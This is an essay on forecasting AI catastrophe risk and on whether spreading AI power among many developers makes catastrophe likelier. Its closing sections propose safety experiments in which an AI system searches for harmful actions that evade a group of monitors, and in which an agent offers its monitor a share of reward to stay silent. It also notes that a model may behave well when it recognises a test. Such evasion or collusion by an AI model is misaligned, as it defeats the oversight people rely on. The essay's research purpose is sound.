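The forecasters underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. For one of these, AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

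Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey calculated that, leaving out seven people who answered zero, the tournament's estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Nothing in the record so far shows whose estimates were more accurate.

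The experts on the 2026 panel think catastrophe by 2100 is about five times as likely with rapid AI progress (10%) as with slow progress (2%). Forecasters who underestimated progress may therefore have underestimated the danger too, although faster progress could also bring better defences. Suppose these two speeds were the only possibilities. Someone who accepted the experts' figures and thought rapid progress 20% likely would put the total risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they came to think rapid progress 80% likely, their estimate would rise to 8.4%, without any new evidence about alignment or institutions.

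### The missing question

To judge whether distributing power makes a catastrophe less likely, we would need two estimates from each forecaster: the risk if a few developers control advanced AI, and the risk if many hold comparable power. None of these surveys reports both. The Forecasting Research Institute varies the speed of progress instead. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, told the public to expect a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better alignment. His forecast is also conditional on something else, the state of alignment, rather than on how many parties hold power.

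*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports the largest recent survey on whether the ability to build frontier AI will stay concentrated. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses from April to June 2026, mostly from North America. Respondents estimated how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Of the respondents, 54% expected the ability to spread and 46% expected it to stay concentrated. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the scale.

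Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the split reflects two views of the technology. If better AI keeps requiring more data and computing power, only a few developers will be able to afford it. If someone finds a much cheaper method, many more could join them. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older.

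The same respondents expected weak international rules. Their average forecast was 32 on a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforceable rules, and more than 80% answered below 50. Since 54% expected AI to spread, at least a third of all respondents must have expected it to spread without coherent rules (54% + 80% − 100% = 34%). Fewer than a fifth can have expected what many supporters of distribution hope for, which is that many parties have advanced AI and keep agreements about it.

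In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked respondents to rank four worlds by stability. Each world combined either concentrated or widespread AI with either coherent or fragmented rules. This was the closest CFR came to asking about catastrophe, but CFR defined stability by the likelihood of great-power conflict, crisis and disruption, so a lasting dictatorship or a quiet loss of human control could have counted as stable. Brandt and Segal's summary of the results does not include the ranking.

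Asking forecasters for the two missing numbers would not show whether distributing power reduces the risk, because whatever concentrates power may also be dangerous in itself. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and concentration has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Fast progress carries a 20% risk and leads to a concentrated world 80% of the time, while slow progress carries a 4% risk and leads to one 20% of the time. A forecaster who knew all this would still report a risk of 16.8% in a concentrated world and 7.2% in a distributed one. The risk is lower in the distributed world only because that world usually results from slow progress.

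This could easily happen, because more than 60% of CFR's respondents said that a serious AI accident would concentrate AI capabilities, and a world that has just had such an accident is probably dangerous for reasons other than concentration. A useful question would therefore hold as much else constant as possible, for example by comparing a world with three leading developers to one with 30, with equally rapid progress and the same state of alignment research in both.

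### Multiplying the ways to survive

Another approach is to split doom into smaller questions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
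- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of this by multiplying the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance of success gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times the 0.01% that an optimist gets by giving each a 90% chance.

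The method helps people see where they disagree. Someone who expects a ban to work, for example, can see how much of their optimism depends on the ban. The method also makes extreme confidence look harder to justify, which is Cappelen and colleagues' main conclusion. They argue the risk is at least 5% on fairly moderate assumptions.

The multiplication is correct, but the numbers are hard to estimate because the same conditions can make several stories fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a technical plateau and a separate 50% chance that developers are in an intense race. A ban, alignment and oversight each have a 20% chance of success during a race and an 80% chance otherwise. Each story still has a 50% chance of success overall, but the probability of doom is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 13%, about twice the earlier answer.

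Cappelen and colleagues' method can also produce 13%, but only if the forecaster updates each estimate to account for the earlier failures. Once a ban has failed, a race looks more likely, so the chance that alignment fails rises to 68%. Once alignment has failed as well, the chance that oversight fails rises to about 76%. A forecaster who gives oversight a 50% chance of working without considering the earlier failures will miss this increase.

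When one safeguard succeeds, it can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. More than 70% of CFR's respondents thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, which gives this worry some support. The worry is still a weak reason to leave out safety systems, since an accident might not lead to a useful ban.

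The estimate also depends on how many stories someone lists. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would halve it from 6.25% to about 3.1%. The four stories also fit some kinds of disaster badly. For example, alignment might not stop a terrorist from misusing an AI system that has no harmful goals of its own. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an open takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. In the accumulative case, there may be no single event that a safeguard either prevents or fails to prevent.

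The estimates by Cappelen and colleagues cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out a world in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives, so they omit some permanent losses of control.

Distribution is also hard to judge because having more developers makes a worldwide ban harder to agree on but may improve oversight if rivals look for one another's failures. Suppose each of the four stories starts with a 50% chance of success, so the risk that all four fail is 6.25%. If distribution lowers the ban's chance to 30% and raises oversight's to 65%, the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 6.1%, which is almost the same.

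### Adding up the routes to catastrophe

Breaking the risk down by route makes these trade-offs clearer. The figures in the table are invented. Each is the chance that the route in that row is the one that causes an AI catastrophe, so the figures can be added together.

| Route | Concentrated world | Distributed world |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 6% | 4% |
| Misuse | 1% | 4% |
| Conflict | 2% | 4% |
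| Seizure of power by a few people | 5% | 1% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 4% | 5% |
| **Total** | **18%** | **18%** |
| **Total without seizure by a few people** | **13%** | **17%** |

The two worlds are equally dangerous if a permanent human dictatorship counts as a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the concentrated world is four percentage points safer. Counting a dictatorship as half as bad as the other outcomes gives a risk of 15.5% for the concentrated world and 17.5% for the distributed one. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the first five rows and still disagree about whether distributing power helps, because they define catastrophe differently.

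Many people who work on AI risk take dictatorship seriously. In the safety leaders' survey, 43 of 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. Others were unsure what disempowerment should include. One respondent would not call it disempowerment if human values still had a major influence on the future, even if today's humans were gone.

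The table also separates the claim about distribution from the claim about cooperative AI. Suppose research on cooperative AI halves the risk of conflict in the distributed world, from 4% to 2%, but makes collusion easier and so raises the risk of takeover from 4% to 5%. The total risk in the distributed world falls to 17%, so the research was worth doing. If it had raised the risk of takeover to 7%, it would have done more harm than good.

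Better defences against misuse might not make the distributed world safer than the centralised one if dictatorship doesn't count as a catastrophe. If they halved misuse in the distributed world, its total risk would be 15%, compared with 13% in the centralised world. With dictatorship included, the distributed world would be safer, at 16% compared with 18%.

A government can choose a policy but not an outcome, so it needs more than reliable risk figures for both worlds to decide what to do. Suppose a government uses the narrow definition and tries to gain control of all advanced AI. It has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would leave a risk of 13%, and a 50% chance of failing and leaving behind a hostile race, with a risk of 25%. The average risk is 19%, higher than the 17% it would have faced by accepting a distributed world. MIRI's doubts about a single national project are partly about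 this transition.

### Signs to watch

Nobody can measure these risks directly, so the best available evidence is whether the world starts to look more like one outcome than another. The table compares four outcomes: stable distribution, a race to disaster, concentration, and gradual loss of control.

| Sign | Stable distribution | Racing to disaster | Concentration | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
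| The leader's margin | Small | Small, and the lead changes often | Growing | No clear prediction |
| Likeness of model failures | Falling | Stays high as rivals copy one another | Rising as more people depend on one developer | No clear prediction |
| Losses to attacks | Falling as defences improve | Rising | Falling if the leader restricts access | No clear prediction |
| Agreements kept at a cost | Rivals keep them | Rivals avoid or break them | The leader sets the rules | Rivals keep them, but none limits automation |
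| People's share of income and decisions | Steady | No clear change before disaster | Moves to a few people | Falls for nearly everyone |

The leader's margin matters only relative to how long attacks and defences take, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Open-weight models trail by three to eight months, but the more important gap is between the leading companies' unreleased models, which outsiders can't see. If that gap shrank but the time needed for an attack shrank even more, concentration could become more likely even though the race looked closer.

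Tests have found that models from different companies often make the same errors. If these shared errors become less common as more developers join, distribution is providing the independent checks its supporters want. So far, however, models' errors have become more alike as the models have improved, and if that continues, each new developer will add less safety than it seems to.

Financial losses are a better measure of the damage from cyberattacks than the number of exploited software flaws, which has risen sharply in 2026. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses well below $70 billion despite rapid progress would suggest that defenders are doing better than expected, but would be weak evidence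 about biological attacks.

Agreements that require developers to make sacrifices most clearly distinguish stable distribution from a race. So far, developers have made promises and given evaluators access, but the restraint that required the greatest sacrifice came from a government order. A stronger sign of stable distribution would be two rivals each delaying a profitable model because of an agreement, with outside inspectors confirming that neither had continued in secret.

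People's share of income and decisions is the only sign in the table that clearly separates stable distribution from gradual loss. Workers' share of income is fairly easy to track, but it could fall without anyone losing control, for instance if most people owned shares and voted on how to tax those shares. People's share of decisions is harder to measure. If officials overrule an AI system less often each year, they may have lost the ability to do so, or the system may be making fewer mistakes. A better measure is whether officials could still take a task back from the system.

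Some signs may appear only after people have lost the means to respond, too late to help prevent a catastrophe. The national security practitioners disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. They also said no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning.

### How much should one sign change a view?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, shows how far to move. Suppose someone thinks it is 50% likely that distributing power lowers the risk of catastrophe. They then watch for two rivals to keep a costly agreement for a year. They think this has a 40% chance of happening if distribution lowers the risk and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If it happens, the new probability is

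0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 67%.

Only the ratio of 40% to 20% matters here, so any sign that is twice as likely if distribution helps as if it doesn't raises the probability that it helps from 50% to 67%. The same sign moves a sceptic from 20% to 33% and a supporter from 80% to 89%, so one observation can bring people closer without making them agree.

A year without a kept agreement is also evidence. It has a 60% chance of happening if distribution helps and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so the person who began at 50% should move down to 43%. Supporters who would raise their estimate after a kept agreement also have to lower it, by a smaller amount, when none appears.

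A second sign, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability from 67% to 80%. But signs often share a cause. If two companies keep an agreement and then two governments praise it, the praise adds almost no evidence, because the governments were likely to praise the agreement once the companies had succeeded.

Some of the most discussed events fit every outcome about equally well, so they should hardly change anyone's view on this question. Examples include a new record on an AI test and a chief executive's call for caution, which takes little effort and would make sense in a stable world, in a race, or as part of an attempt to keep a lead. Rising wages don't rule out gradual disempowerment either, because in Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages grow early in automation and collapse later.

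A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that distribution helps. Suppose the annual risk is 1% if distribution helps and 2% if it doesn't. A safe year is then 99% likely in the first case and 98% likely in the second, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that distribution helps would move to only 50.3%. Ten safe years would move them to about 53%.

Accidents are more informative, but people on both sides can cite the same one as evidence. The attack on Hugging Face shows that one company's agents can harm another company, and that a separately owned company may be the first to give a warning. To learn from the next accident, people should decide in advance which details matter, such as who detected it, how long that took, and whether other developers' monitors would have raised an alarm.

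### Tests that researchers could run now

The easiest test is a better survey. A forecasting panel could ask each member to estimate the risk from each of the five routes in a world with three leading developers and in one with 30, assuming the same speed of progress and the same state of alignment research in both. It could report the total risk with and without human dictatorship included. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether forecasters disagree about AI, institutions or what counts as doom.

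Researchers could also test whether monitors from different companies catch harmful actions that copies of a single monitor would miss. They could have five monitors from different companies watch the same AI agent, then repeat the test with five copies of the best single monitor. In each test, another AI system would search for harmful actions that evade all five monitors. Most studies of shared errors measure accidental mistakes, but this test would measure errors that a hostile system could exploit. If the searching system evaded the mixed group almost as easily as the copies, spreading AI development across companies would add little protection of this kind.

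A related test would let an AI agent offer its monitor a share of its reward for staying silent. Researchers could vary whether the two came from the same model family. Frequent deals between different families would support MIRI's fear that rival AI systems will bargain at people's expense. Refusals would be weaker evidence against it, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test, or when the prize is much smaller than control of the world. Adding a bystander to cooperation games could show whether contracts and mediators make agents more willing to harm outsiders.

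Anthropic already has more reports of software flaws than maintainers can handle, so someone has to decide which projects get help first, and could do so by lottery. The winners would get a paid engineer and AI-written repairs along with their reports, while the other projects would get the usual reports until more help became available. Researchers would compare how long working fixes took to reach users in each group. If fixes arrived much sooner for the winners, that would suggest wide access can favour defenders over attackers when someone pays for the repairs. A small difference would suggest that the delay comes from something else, such as users who don't install updates.

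Two rival developers could rehearse a slowdown by agreeing, with permission from competition authorities, to postpone one type of training run for a few months and let evaluators into both companies. One company would then start a harmless decoy run of that type without telling the evaluators when. The time they took to notice it would give a first real estimate of a number that Fudenberg and Koh's models depend on. If they never found it, that would be a bad sign for any agreement based on inspection.

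Governments and companies could test their own dependence on AI with a similar exercise. For example, an office that uses AI to assess benefit claims could have its staff work without it for one week a year and record how many claims they completed, how many mistakes they made, and whether anyone could still explain the rules. Staff would probably work more slowly, which might not matter. But if staff in many offices could do less of the work each year, at any speed, that would be evidence of gradual disempowerment, even if the AI systems had made no mistakes and every company and state still had rivals.
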